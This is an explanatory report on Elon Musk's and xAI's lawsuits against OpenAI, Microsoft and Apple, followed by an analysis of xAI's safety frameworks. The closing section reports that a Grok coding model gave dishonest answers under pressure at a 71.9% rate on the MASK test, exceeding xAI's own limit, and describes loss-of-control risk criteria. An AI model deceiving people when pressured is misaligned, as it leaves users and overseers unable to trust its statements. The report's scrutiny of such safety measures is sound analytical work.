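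The second theory relied on section 8 of the Clayton Act, which bars competing companies from sharing directors or officers, who could pass prices and plans between them. Hoffman had been on Microsoft's board since 2017 and was on OpenAI's from March 2018 to March 2023. Templeton was Microsoft's nonvoting observer on OpenAI's board from November 2023 to July 2024.

The remaining claims were about the combined power of OpenAI and Microsoft. According to the complaint, they held about 69% of the generative AI market at the end of 2023, followed by Amazon's cloud business with 8%. Musk and xAI called this a monopoly, or at least an attempt at one. They said the two companies had built it through exclusive dealing, because Microsoft had an exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology and OpenAI had to buy its computing from Microsoft. They also accused both of selling below cost, noting that OpenAI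 was on track to lose $5 billion that year. They argued that the two had in effect merged without any regulator's approval, and quoted what Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said around the time of Altman's brief dismissal in 2023, "We are below them, above them, around them."

The 69% figure looks weak. The lawyers offered it "on information and belief", meaning the plaintiffs believed it but didn't know it first-hand. They gave chatbots and models such as ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Claude and Grok as examples of competing products, yet second place in their figures went to a cloud provider with no product on that list. The number probably measured something other than how many people used each chatbot.

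It also counts OpenAI and Microsoft as one. "Microsoft is now OpenAI, and OpenAI, Microsoft," the lawyers wrote, but the claim about shared directors works only if the two are competitors. Plaintiffs may make alternative arguments that contradict each other, and two companies can be partners in one business and rivals in another. Microsoft listed OpenAI as a competitor for the first time in its annual report for the year to June 2024. Still, xAI would eventually have had to persuade a court that the two were close enough to add their market shares together, even though its conspiracy claim required them to be separate.

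### Why the judge refused to intervene in March 2025

On 29 November 2024, Musk, Zilis and xAI asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that keeps things as they are while a case goes on. They wanted the court to stop the alleged investor condition, the sharing of directors and of information gained through it, OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company, and its dealings with businesses in which the defendants had a financial interest.

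A plaintiff seeking a preliminary injunction must normally show that it will probably win the case and that, without the injunction, it will suffer harm in the meantime that money cannot repair. The court also considers which side a temporary order would hurt more, and the public interest. Judge Gonzalez Rogers denied all four requests on 4 March 2025 and explained why in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025).

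On the investor condition, the judge first removed Musk from the claim because he "is not xAI" and had shown no antitrust injury of his own. xAI could continue, but its evidence was three newspaper articles, which she gave little weight because they were second-hand accounts of what unnamed people had told reporters. xAI admitted that it could not produce a sworn statement from a single investor. Its finance chief swore that one OpenAI investor had told him it would not back xAI because of the condition, but xAI filed his statement late, and it was also hearsay. xAI also had no evidence of an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, and Microsoft's heavy investment in OpenAI did not prove one.

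Altman disputed this under oath, denying that anyone had to give up investing in competitors to join the round. He said that some investors were going to have ongoing access to OpenAI's confidential information, and that OpenAI told them it would end this access if they made non-passive investments in a competitor. Gonzalez Rogers did not decide whose account was true, but she accepted that such a rule could have a legitimate reason. That reason resembles the one for the ban on shared directors that xAI invoked in the same motion, which is that a person with a role in two rivals can carry information between them.

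xAI's success at raising money also hurt its case. It had collected more than $11 billion, some of it from OpenAI's own investors, so it was hard to argue that OpenAI had shut it out of the capital market. A company can lose investors unfairly and still raise a great deal, but xAI had to show irreparable harm and could point to only one investor who had turned it down.

The court found too little proof at an early stage of the case. Its ruling does not establish that OpenAI never pressured its investors, and investors who wanted a place in OpenAI's next funding round had a reason to keep quiet.

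The claim about directors failed because Hoffman had left OpenAI's board more than a year and a half before Musk filed it, and Templeton had left four months before. Law360's *Feds Back Musk's Microsoft-OpenAI Board Overlap Concerns* reported that federal antitrust agencies had partly supported Musk, telling the court that a director's resignation does not by itself make such a claim moot. Otherwise, companies could share directors until somebody sued, and then stop. Gonzalez Rogers replied that this principle protects a case that was live when the plaintiff filed it. There was no evidence that either director was about to return, so an injunction would have had nothing to stop, and she dismissed the claim without saying that the arrangement had been lawful.

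The charity claim did best. The judge found the early emails "highly suggestive", although no contract or gift document set conditions on Musk's donations, but she weighed them against evidence that Musk had himself considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company. She called his chance of winning a "toss-up", which was not enough for an injunction. But she also wrote that using the public's money to fund a nonprofit's conversion would cause serious and irreparable harm, and she offered him an early trial on that question. If he accepted, she would put the other claims on hold, because the whole case would probably not be ready until 2027 or 2028.

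### The offer to buy OpenAI's assets

On 10 February 2025, while Gonzalez Rogers was still considering the injunction, Musk's lawyer wrote to OpenAI's board on behalf of a group of buyers, offering $97.375 billion for all the assets of OpenAI's nonprofit parent. The injunction Musk was seeking would have barred the same nonprofit from transferring any material assets to anyone.

OpenAI's lawyers gave the letter to the judge and argued that Musk evidently objected to any transfer except one to himself. Musk's lawyers called the letter "entirely irrelevant". Gonzalez Rogers wrote that she did not need to consider it, because Musk had failed to meet his burden anyway, "although it does undermine the claim of irreparable harm". The sale never took place.

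The offer can be read as consistent with Musk's lawsuit. If OpenAI's directors were going to move the charity's assets into a for-profit company, the charity ought to get a fair price, and an outside bid is a good way to find it. A sale would also have given the nonprofit $97 billion to spend on its mission. These reasons would justify a bid, but not Musk's ownership of OpenAI.

The sale would have increased concentration in every sense Musk had complained about. His own lawyers had told the court that Grok "competes directly" with ChatGPT, and Musk would have had a leading role in both. How much the deal would have added to anyone's market power is uncertain, because xAI was small and Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's technology that a buyer might have had to respect. The change in personal control would have been larger, because the nonprofit controlled OpenAI's other companies and whoever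 bought its assets could expect to direct ChatGPT's development. Musk already ran xAI and X when he made the 2025 bid, and OpenAI had grown from a start-up with no product to sell, when he wanted a majority of it in 2017, into the best-known AI company in the world. His partners in the bid might have limited his power, depending on how they divided the votes.

The counterweight argument does not help Musk much here, because this purchase would have left one fewer strong competitor. He could still have said, as he did about Tesla in 2018, that only a combined company could match Google, but he would then be accepting more concentration to resist a bigger rival.

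### What was left for the jury

Gonzalez Rogers (2025), in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, narrowed the first phase on 1 May. She dismissed the claim that the emails formed an express contract but let Musk argue that the parties' conduct implied one. She also allowed his fraud claims against Altman, Brockman and OpenAI to proceed, but dismissed his false advertising claim, partly because he had helped write the public statements that he said had misled him.

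In January 2026 the judge refused to end the case before trial. She wrote that the evidence was unclear, but Musk claimed to have attached two conditions to his donations, that OpenAI be open source and that it remain a nonprofit, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. Shortly before the trial she let him drop the fraud claims, Particle's *Musk v. OpenAI Heads to Trial After Judge Narrows Case* reported.

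Two claims against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman remained. The first was breach of charitable trust. Musk alleged that they had taken money for a particular charitable purpose and used it for something else. The second was unjust enrichment, an allegation that they had kept a benefit that in fairness they should give back. Musk also accused Microsoft of helping with the breach. None of these claims required him to prove anything about market shares or the danger of concentrated AI.

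Musk wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman, undo OpenAI's for-profit structure, and order up to $134 billion paid to its nonprofit arm. (*Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) uses a higher figure in its title.) *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (Daily Journal, 2026) reports that the $134 billion figure came from an expert witness, C. Paul Wazzan, who traced that much of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations. Musk donated $38 million, so Wazzan's figure attributes roughly $3,500 of later value to each dollar.

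Musk made some of these demands only weeks before the trial. OpenAI accused him of a "legal ambush", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Accuses Musk of ‘Ambush’ as $100 Billion-Plus Trial Looms* (2026). *OpenAI Says Musk Remedy Shift Leaves 'No Case Left To Try'* (Perlman, 2026) describes the company's objection to the late request to remove Altman as chief executive.

Musk would not have gained financially from winning, at least not directly, because the money would have gone to the charity. But xAI might have gained indirectly, because a court order that removed OpenAI's leaders and undid its corporate structure would have made it harder for OpenAI to raise money just as it was preparing to sell shares to the public. The same order might have put OpenAI back under a board with no stake in its profits, which is close to what Musk said he had paid for. He could have wanted both results, and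 it is unclear from the remedies alone which mattered more to him.

### xAI in the courtroom

The trial began on 27 April 2026, with Musk as the first witness. OpenAI's lawyers asked why he had founded a for-profit AI company if he thought AI was too dangerous for profit-seekers. He answered that he objected to turning a charity into a business, but not to businesses as such. His lawyers had already described xAI to the court as a public benefit corporation that he started to "effectuate his longstanding commitments to open-source AI".

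That answer is enough for the legal claim, since a donor can own a company in the same field as a charity and still object that the charity misused his gift. It is less convincing on safety. If AGI was so dangerous in 2015 that a charity had to develop it, Musk needed to explain why it was acceptable for his own company to do so in 2023. He may never have been sure about the nonprofit, and his emails from 2015 and 2016 support this explanation. If so, the nonprofit form was less essential to his gift than he told the jury.

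Gonzalez Rogers raised the same point while the jury was out of the room. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) quotes her as saying that the "entire trial is a gigantic irony". She observed that Musk alleged safety risks from OpenAI's for-profit structure while building a for-profit company "in the exact space". TechRadar worded the remark slightly differently, so her exact words are uncertain without the official transcript, but both reports agree on the substance.

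The judge was talking about the safety of for-profit AI when she made this remark, and she doesn't mention concentrated power in either report. She made no finding, though people have since treated the remark as a verdict on Musk's sincerity. She went on to say that the trial was about a charitable trust, and that while there might one day be a federal trial over AI damaging humanity, "that is not this trial". During the three weeks, she repeatedly stopped both sides from offering evidence about AI safety, and she would not let the lawyers answer jurors' questions about it.

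The jury never reached the "unclean hands" defence, which might have produced a finding on Musk's own conduct. Under this doctrine, a person who asks a court for fairness can lose if he behaved wrongly in the same matter. OpenAI argued that Musk had tried to hire away its staff to create a rival AI business. More broadly, the defendants said that he had "engaged in the same conduct he is criticizing", in the words of Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*.

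### The verdict of 18 May 2026

Nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and agreed unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, so the judge did not have to follow it. According to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), she accepted it as the court's own decision the same day and dismissed the claims from the bench, including the one against Microsoft. She said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding and that she would issue a short written ruling later.

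Under the statute of limitations, a claim was too late if Musk knew, or should have known, of the wrong before a cutoff date. The site devtake lists the cutoff dates for the three claims as 5 August 2021, 5 August 2022 and 14 November 2021. Musk had three years to bring the charitable trust claim, and the first date is exactly three years before he filed his federal suit. The second date fits a two-year limit for unjust enrichment, and the third is three years before he added Microsoft.

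Both sides had a plausible account of when the limitations period began. OpenAI pointed out that Musk's direct donations stopped in 2017 and that it set up its for-profit arm in 2019. Musk said the breach was not complete, or at least that he did not know of it, until Microsoft's $10 billion deal in 2023, which removed the limits on investors' profits. If the period began with that deal, he sued in time.

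Musk's warnings about concentration may have made his version harder to believe. He publicly complained in 2020, before all three cutoff dates, that Microsoft had captured OpenAI. He could answer that suspecting a takeover is different from knowing that someone has broken a charitable trust. The jurors gave no reasons, so it is unclear how much his warnings influenced them.

The Daily Journal wrote that the jury also found for Microsoft on the deadline, while Law360 wrote that the jury did not need to decide whether Microsoft had aided the breach. Both can be right, because the jurors could have found the claim against Microsoft late without considering what Microsoft had done. Images of the verdict form in The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) show that they answered only questions about timing.

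Each side then overstated the result. Musk said anyone who had followed the case knew Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity, and that the only question was when they did it, but the jury did not find that they had. Savitt told reporters that the decision was "substantive" and that the jurors had found Musk's stories to be "just that: stories, not facts". The jurors rejected Musk's account of when he learned of the alleged wrong, but did not decide whether OpenAI's founders made him a promise in 2015 or broke it later.

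### The appeal and the unfinished antitrust claims

Musk immediately said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that he called Gonzalez Rogers a "terrible activist Oakland judge" who had used the jury "as a fig leaf". The decision was legally hers, since the jury was only advisory. But she could have ended the case earlier, and she twice refused to throw it out as filed too late, first on a motion to dismiss and again before trial, because she thought a jury should weigh the conflicting accounts.

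As of late May 2026, Musk's lawyers were still preparing the appeal, and the Ninth Circuit had not ruled. The appeal will be difficult because appeals courts readily correct legal errors but seldom overturn factual findings supported by evidence, and the judge indicated that when his time to sue ran out was a question of fact. His best chance is probably to show that she gave the jury the wrong legal test for when the time limit begins. Even if he won, the likely result would be another hearing on the charity claims, since no court has yet decided them.

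The antitrust claims are separate. In their *Second Amended Complaint* (2025), filed that May, Musk's lawyers removed the claims the judge had dismissed and left most of the rest unchanged. The table shows where each antitrust theory stood after the verdict.

| Allegation | Main federal law | What the judge had done | Position in late May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI made investors agree not to fund rivals | Sherman Act, section 1 | Refused an injunction and removed Musk from the claim, leaving xAI | Undecided |
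| OpenAI and Microsoft shared directors | Clayton Act, section 8 | Dismissed it, because both people had already left OpenAI's board | Dismissed |
| Together they monopolized generative AI, or tried to | Sherman Act, section 2 | Postponed it | Undecided |
| They tied each other up in exclusive deals | Clayton Act, section 3 | Postponed it | Undecided |
| They merged in all but name | Clayton Act, section 7 | Postponed it | Undecided |

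On the day of the verdict, Swift (2026) wrote in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims* that both sides were turning to a possible second phase on the antitrust claims. A week later, Swift reported that Musk's team was preparing for it. The jury's finding does not settle those claims, because OpenAI's funding round took place in October 2024, only weeks before xAI sued over it.

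The antitrust claims may have become harder to prove. Swift noted that the trial had produced a great deal of testimony about intense competition in AI. Musk's lawyers would have to explain how OpenAI and Microsoft could monopolize such a competitive market. They would also need newer figures than the 69% from the end of 2023, and better evidence about the investors than three newspaper articles. A second phase would give xAI a chance to obtain that evidence by questioning the investors under oath.

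## How did X and xAI argue that Apple and OpenAI were shutting out competitors?

On 25 August 2025, X and xAI sued Apple and OpenAI in federal court in Fort Worth, Texas. They argued that by building ChatGPT into the iPhone, Apple had given OpenAI a supply of user requests that no rival could match, which would keep OpenAI ahead. The judge let the case go forward without deciding whether they were right. X and xAI settled with Apple in September 2026 on confidential terms and kept their claims against OpenAI. Much of their argument also applies to Grok's integration into X, although Grok has a far smaller share of the chatbot market than ChatGPT.

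### Two alleged monopolies

X and xAI opened their *Complaint* by calling the case "a tale of two monopolists joining forces". They said Apple had about 65% of the US smartphone market and OpenAI had at least 80% of the market for generative AI chatbots, which would leave at most 20% for Grok, Gemini, Claude and all the others.

Both figures are disputable. A 65% share is near the lower end of the range in which courts usually find monopoly power. The 80% share counts only chatbots, and it would be much lower if the market included the AI answers that Google shows above its search results. Musk and xAI attributed a combined 69% share to OpenAI and Microsoft in the California case, but they defined the market differently there, so that figure does not strictly conflict with the 80%.

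X and xAI argued that Apple had a motive to help OpenAI and hold back X and Grok because AI threatens the iPhone. If people could do most things through a "super app" such as the one Musk wants X to become, with the hard computing done elsewhere, they would have less reason to buy an expensive phone. But ChatGPT could become that kind of app too, so it would make little sense for Apple to strengthen it for this reason. Apple also sued OpenAI over trade secrets in July 2026, which makes it harder to see the two as lasting allies, though they might have been on better terms when they made the deal.

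In their lawsuit, X and xAI objected to two kinds of conduct. The first was the partnership that Apple and OpenAI announced in June 2024. Siri, the iPhone's voice assistant, can offer to pass requests it cannot handle well to ChatGPT, and users can also ask ChatGPT to write text or answer questions about an image. X and xAI said that iPhone owners who wanted a chatbot built into these features had to use ChatGPT, even if they preferred Grok.

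X and xAI's other argument concerned how Apple ran the App Store. Two weeks before the lawsuit, Musk had accused Apple of favouring ChatGPT in the store's rankings, as Fortune (2025) reported. X and xAI added that Apple had been slow to approve updates to the Grok app, and that its editors had left X and Grok out of the "Must Have" section, where ChatGPT often appeared.

The ranking claim is weak. Musk had said that no AI company except OpenAI could reach first place, but X users replied that the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek had briefly done so earlier that year, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The argument about the "Must Have" list is stronger because Apple's staff choose what goes on it. But a shop can normally recommend whichever products it likes, so X and xAI would have needed to show that Apple's choices reduced their downloads enough to weaken competition.

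### How a default could keep the leader ahead

X and xAI mainly argued that the chatbot that comes with the phone receives more prompts (the questions and instructions users type or speak). Its developer uses those prompts to improve the model, and the better model attracts more users, who send more prompts. They argued that rivals receive fewer prompts, improve more slowly, and never reach the scale they need to compete.

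A US court accepted a similar argument in August 2024, when Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in internet search, partly by paying Apple and others to make Google the default. He agreed that most people keep the default and that a search engine improves as it handles more queries. But Google's contracts covered about half of all US searches, and X and xAI had to show that the ChatGPT deal affected a comparable share of chatbot use.

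X and xAI suggested that the iPhone's ChatGPT integration could give OpenAI up to 55% of potential chatbot prompts. Ars Technica's *OpenAI mocks Musk's math in suit over iPhone/ChatGPT integration* (2025) described how OpenAI's lawyers reconstructed that number. X and xAI had apparently divided the 1.5 billion requests Siri receives worldwide each day by the 2.7 billion prompts all chatbots received daily in 2024, which gives 55.6%.

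The calculation overstates the iPhone's share. Apple switched on the ChatGPT feature only in December 2024, so the 2.7 billion prompts included almost none of Siri's requests. If all of those requests became chatbot prompts, the total would rise to 4.2 billion and the iPhone's share would be 36%. The difference could matter in court because plaintiffs in exclusive dealing cases usually have to show foreclosure of roughly 40% or 50% of a market, according to a federal appeals court's 2001 ruling against Microsoft.

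Even the 36% figure depends on Siri sending every request to ChatGPT, but Siri handles timers, phone calls and many other requests itself. OpenAI also pointed out that the feature works only on newer iPhones and that owners have to turn it on. Suppose that a third of Siri's requests come from phones that can use ChatGPT, half of those come from people who have turned it on, and Siri passes on one in ten of what remains. OpenAI would then get 25 million prompts a day, or about 0.9% of the total. These fractions are invented, and the true ones may be several times higher, but they would have to be far higher than that to reach 36%. The figures needed to settle this were in Apple's and OpenAI's records, which X and xAI could not see when they sued.

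OpenAI cannot learn from all the prompts it receives. When Apple announced the feature, it said OpenAI would not store requests from people who used ChatGPT without an account. If users link an account, their own ChatGPT settings apply, and OpenAI may be able to train on what they send. OpenAI could still gain in other ways, because someone who first uses ChatGPT through Siri may later install the app or pay for a subscription.

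Prompts are also only one ingredient of a good model. xAI built Grok 4 without any prompts from Siri, by spending heavily on chips and using data from X. The model was released in July 2025, a little over two years after Musk founded the company, and it matched or beat the best models of the time on several tests. This shows that a rich newcomer could build a competitive model, but it is weaker evidence that one could win customers, since most people do not choose a chatbot by comparing test scores.

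iPhone owners could still install the Grok app, open Grok in a browser or use it inside X. This is probably the strongest practical answer to the lawsuit, but it is incomplete. Google's rivals were also a few taps away on every iPhone, and Mehta still found that the default harmed them. A separate app is also at a disadvantage because users have to remember to open it, while Siri can pass a request to ChatGPT as soon as someone makes it. The inflated 55% figure is little help in estimating how many people the default diverts.

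### Whether the deal was exclusive

Apple and OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case on 30 September 2025. Apple's lawyers wrote that the agreement was "expressly not exclusive" and that Apple's plan to work with other chatbots was widely known, according to MLex's *Apple moves to dismiss X Corp.'s US antitrust claims over OpenAI agreement* (2025). OpenAI was its first partner. The lawyers added that antitrust law does not require a company to partner with every chatbot at the same time. They called the alleged harm "speculation on top of speculation", as MacRumors' *Apple Files Motion to Dismiss xAI Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Deal* (2025) reported.

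OpenAI's lawyers argued that materials in X and xAI's complaint contradicted the companies' own claim of exclusivity. In the filing that MLex's *OpenAI moves to dismiss X Corp.'s US antitrust claims over Apple agreement* (2025) summarized, they also accused Musk's companies of trying to give a business grievance "a legal patina". But a selfish motive does not make a competitor's antitrust claim wrong. Competitors bring many such cases because they are the ones who lose sales.

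X and xAI answered that the deal was exclusive in practice. They said that no other chatbot was built into the iPhone's software and that Apple had turned down others that wanted to be. Apple replied on 4 November that X and xAI were confusing having only one partner so far with agreeing to exclude all others, and that they "identify no court that has ever accepted this theory", according to MLex's *Apple files reply supporting dismissal of X Corp. US antitrust claims* (2025).

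Apple has the stronger argument on this point, based on the public evidence, though not by as much as its lawyers suggested. Courts look at how an arrangement works as well as its wording, so Apple could not escape liability just by leaving "exclusive" out of a contract. If Apple had privately promised OpenAI to keep others waiting, or if OpenAI had offered better terms for a head start, the deal could have excluded rivals without saying so. But Apple may also have refused rivals for ordinary reasons. Adding a chatbot to an operating system takes engineering work, and Apple would have to answer for the chatbot's mistakes. Apple also had reason to be cautious about Grok, which had posted antisemitic messages on X and praised Hitler in July 2025.

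In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that a new version of Siri would be based on Google's Gemini models. The deal supports Apple's claim that it had not tied itself to OpenAI, but it did not give users the choice of chatbots that X and xAI wanted. Musk objected to this deal too, writing on X that it seemed an unreasonable concentration of power for Google, which also has Android and Chrome.

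### What the judge decided in November 2025

Judge Mark Pittman refused to dismiss the case on 13 November 2025. He did not explain his decision and told both sides to file further arguments, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Apple Lose Bid to Toss Musk xAI Suit Over Competition* (2025). MLex's *Apple, OpenAI fail to get X Corp.'s US antitrust case dismissed* (2025) reported that he did indicate summary judgment would be a better stage to address the issues. At that stage, a judge reviews the evidence the parties have gathered and can end a case if no reasonable jury could find for one of them.

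Pittman decided little at this stage because, on a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks whether they could plausibly add up to a violation. He had no reason to check whether OpenAI had 80% of the market or whether Apple had agreed to keep Grok out, and he did not endorse the theory about prompts and scale. His order gave X and xAI the right to demand documents and testimony, which they needed because Apple and OpenAI held the contract and the usage figures. Varona (2025), in *Apple, OpenAI Can't Yet Nix XAI Antitrust Suit, Judge Says*, noted that Pittman also suggested resolving the case without a jury trial.

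In February 2026 OpenAI (2026) asked the court to make X and xAI produce more evidence, and in April X complained that OpenAI had "persistently evaded" X's requests. X also wanted to search the files of Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive. A judge refused in May but let X search the files of Apple's head of software, according to Law360's *X Corp. et al v. Apple Inc. et al*. Nobody has made public any evidence from these searches of a secret promise of exclusivity.

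### The settlement with Apple

On 14 September 2026, X and SpaceXAI told the court that they had resolved their claims against Apple, and Pittman dismissed them the same day. Katz (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims* that the dismissal was with prejudice, so the companies cannot bring the same claims again. The companies did not disclose the terms, so Apple may have paid money, promised Grok a place on the iPhone, or given up nothing.

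OpenAI filed an emergency motion the next day to see the agreement, arguing that its terms might undermine SpaceXAI's remaining case against it. The suspicion was reasonable. If Apple had agreed to add Grok beside ChatGPT, for example, OpenAI could have argued that its own contract had never prevented this. Pittman ordered Apple and SpaceXAI to give him a copy to read in private, as Law360's *SpaceXAI, Apple Must Show Texas Judge Antitrust Deal Terms* reported. He then refused OpenAI's request because he found the settlement irrelevant to the claims against OpenAI, according to Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*. His finding makes it less likely that any term plainly contradicted the remaining case, but little else can be inferred from it.

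The settlement does not release OpenAI. Companies that break antitrust law together are normally each liable for the whole loss, so X and SpaceXAI can seek full damages from OpenAI alone. A court would triple the damages before subtracting any payment from Apple. If a jury found a loss of $1 billion and Apple had paid $200 million, OpenAI would owe $2.8 billion. X and SpaceXAI would still have to prove that Apple and OpenAI had made an unlawful agreement, with Apple no longer a defendant.

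*xAI dismisses its Apple claims, with no terms disclosed* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI denies the claims and calls the lawsuit part of a pattern of harassment by Musk. Pittman had put the case on a four-week trial docket starting 19 October 2026, according to MLex's *X Corp. suit against Apple over anticompetitive agreements set for Oct 2026* (2025). News outlets do not appear to have reported a trial or a ruling on the claims against OpenAI since the settlement. Law360's *X.AI Corp. et al v. OpenAI, Inc. et al* reports that a California judge threw out xAI's separate trade secret suit against OpenAI in June 2026.

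The European Commission could address the same conduct without waiting for an antitrust trial, because the EU's Digital Markets Act lets it designate a very large platform and impose duties on it in advance. Constantin pointed out that the law covers virtual assistants, but the Commission has never designated one. European broadcasters asked it in March 2026 to consider assistants such as Siri. In April, after its first review of the law, the Commission concluded that the law was already well suited to AI and needed no amendment. Neither the American courts nor the Commission has decided whether a phone maker may favour one chatbot in this way.

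### The same theory applied to Grok inside X

X builds Grok into its own product, much as Apple did with ChatGPT. Users can open Grok from X's menu, press a button to have it explain a post, or tag it in a conversation to get a public answer. The table compares the two arrangements, using the market shares that X and xAI alleged.

| | ChatGPT on the iPhone | Grok inside X |
|---|---|---|
| How users meet the chatbot | Siri offers to pass some requests to it | X shows it in the menu and beside posts |
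| Access for other chatbots | None in the first year, though Apple said it planned to add some | None on equal terms |
| Data the developer can learn from | Requests from people who link an account, if their settings allow it | Requests to Grok, and public posts unless the user opts out |
| Platform's position | About 65% of US smartphones | One of several large social networks |
| Chatbot's position | At least 80% of the market | Part of the remaining 20% |

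The first half of the theory, that a prominent place brings prompts a company can learn from, applies to Grok at least as well as to ChatGPT. xAI's access to data is in some ways better than OpenAI's, because it can also train on what people post on X. Since June 2025, X's rules have barred outside developers from using its posts to train their own large models. Apple and OpenAI could argue about whether their deal was exclusive, but X and xAI have the same owner and don't need a contract to favour each other.

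At least one AI developer has accused X of blocking competition, as X accused Apple of doing. Eliza Labs, which makes software for building AI agents that can operate on X, sued two days after X and xAI filed their case in Texas. A California court sent the Eliza Labs case to Texas because the company had agreed to X's terms on where to sue, according to Law360's *Eliza Labs, Inc. et al v. X Corporation*. The ruling decided only where the case would be heard, not whether X broke the law.

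The analogy does not hold for the claim that rivals lose the scale they need. X and xAI attributed 1.5 billion prompts a day to Siri. For Grok to gain that many from X, each of 600 million users would have to send it two or three a day. Even then, people could reach ChatGPT without going through X. A phone's owner uses every app through the operating system, whereas X is just one of those apps. Promotion that could entrench a leader can also help a challenger catch up, and on these figures Grok's place in X probably makes the chatbot market more competitive.

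Another reason American law would treat the two cases differently is that the Supreme Court has held since 1984 that a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary cannot conspire with each other. A rival therefore could not challenge Grok's place in X as an unlawful agreement between X and xAI. It would have to accuse the combined company of monopolizing a market or trying to. The rival might define that market narrowly, such as live public posts by politicians and journalists, where X is stronger. But it would then have to show that chatbot makers need those posts to compete, and ChatGPT became the leader without them.

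Musk can therefore attack the iPhone deal and keep Grok inside X without contradicting himself, as long as his objection is to dominant companies favouring their own partners. His complaint about Gemini can rest on the same principle, because Android and Chrome have far more users than X. He could not consistently object to one company owning both a chatbot and the service where people find it, since his own company does. The defence would also fail if Grok came to lead the market, because the argument that X and xAI made in Fort Worth would then apply to X, even if X promoted Grok exactly as it does now.

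## Which risks do xAI's safety frameworks cover, and do they mention its own power?

xAI has published four versions of its safety framework, and none of them lists its own power, or Musk's, as a risk. The newest version, from June 2026, covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. xAI worries there about people who might misuse Grok, and about Grok itself. Other leading developers also leave their own power out of their frameworks, and California's definition of catastrophic risk does not include it. The EU Code comes closer, because companies that sign it agree to look for further risks, and concentration of power is among the examples they should draw on.

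### From a draft to a fourth version

xAI (2025) dated its first draft 10 February 2025 and planned to replace it within three months. The draft applied only to future models that xAI had not yet begun to develop. It dealt with malicious use and loss of control, and its numerical limits were only examples. For most of them, xAI wrote "X%" and suggested a figure in brackets.

xAI (2025) published a finished version on 20 August, more than three months late. It covered the same two risks, and xAI now set two firm limits that a model had to meet before release. For malicious use, the company concentrated on attacks that could kill more than a hundred people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

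The third version followed on 30 December, just before California's Senate Bill 53 took effect. xAI (2025) renamed the document the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, adopted the state's definition of catastrophic risk, and said the framework complied with the new law. Much of the rest was unchanged from August.

xAI (2026) changed far more in the version that took effect on 30 June 2026. It took many of its terms from the EU Code, treated weapons and cyberattacks as separate domains, and added harmful manipulation. xAI does not appear to have published a later version as of early December 2026. It issued the June framework in the name of xAI LLC, which now trades as SpaceXAI, according to SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026). In October Musk said the name would change again, to SpaceXSI, as Chu (2026) reported in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*.

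| | February 2025 (draft) | August 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main risks | Malicious use, loss of control | Malicious use, loss of control | Malicious use, loss of control | Weapons, cyberattack, loss of control, harmful manipulation |
| Scale of harm in focus | Over 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | Over 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | Over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | No figure |
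| Numerical limits | Eleven, all examples | Under 1 in 20 restricted queries answered; under 1 in 2 answers dishonest on the MASK test | The same two | None |
| Imagined wrongdoers | Users seeking weapons, thieves without a state behind them, the model | "Bad actors" among users, thieves without a state behind them, the model | The same as in August | Malicious users, hostile states, insiders, the model |

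### What the numerical limits required

For the first limit, xAI worked with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio on a set of biology and chemistry questions, some harmless and some restricted. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted questions. That would stop most casual requests but might not stop a patient attacker. If each restricted question had an independent 5% chance of being answered, someone who asked 20 of them would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. xAI could reduce this risk by detecting and blocking people who keep asking, but it set no target for how often it had to detect them.

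The second limit was a dishonesty rate below 50% on the MASK test, in which a tester asks a model a neutral question to find out what it takes to be true, then pressures it to say something else. xAI offered this limit as its criterion for loss of control because it reasoned that people cannot reliably direct a model that deceives them. The watchdog AI Lab Watch, in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, called it "crazy" to treat such a score as showing acceptable risk.

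A week after publishing these limits, xAI released a coding model that exceeded the second one. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* noted that Grok Code Fast 1 had a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. The Information also reported the breach in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*. xAI's explanation was that the model was less capable than Grok 4 in dangerous fields and that few people would use a coding tool as a general assistant.

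That explanation is partly reasonable, since a programmer checking whether code runs depends less on a model's honesty than someone asking it for advice. The August framework also allowed releases whose benefits outweighed the risks a test had identified. But xAI had written in the February draft that safeguards were adequate only if Grok stayed within the stated limits, and it removed that sentence in August. The limit did not prevent the release, and the framework gave nobody a clear right to insist that xAI follow it.

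The draft had other limits that xAI never adopted. Six of them capped Grok's score on tests of dangerous knowledge. One suggested cap was 15% on a test of practical virology, where experts averaged 22.1% in their own specialities. The best models already scored 35.4%, so a limit near 15% would have required effective safeguards. In August xAI kept most of these tests but dropped the caps.

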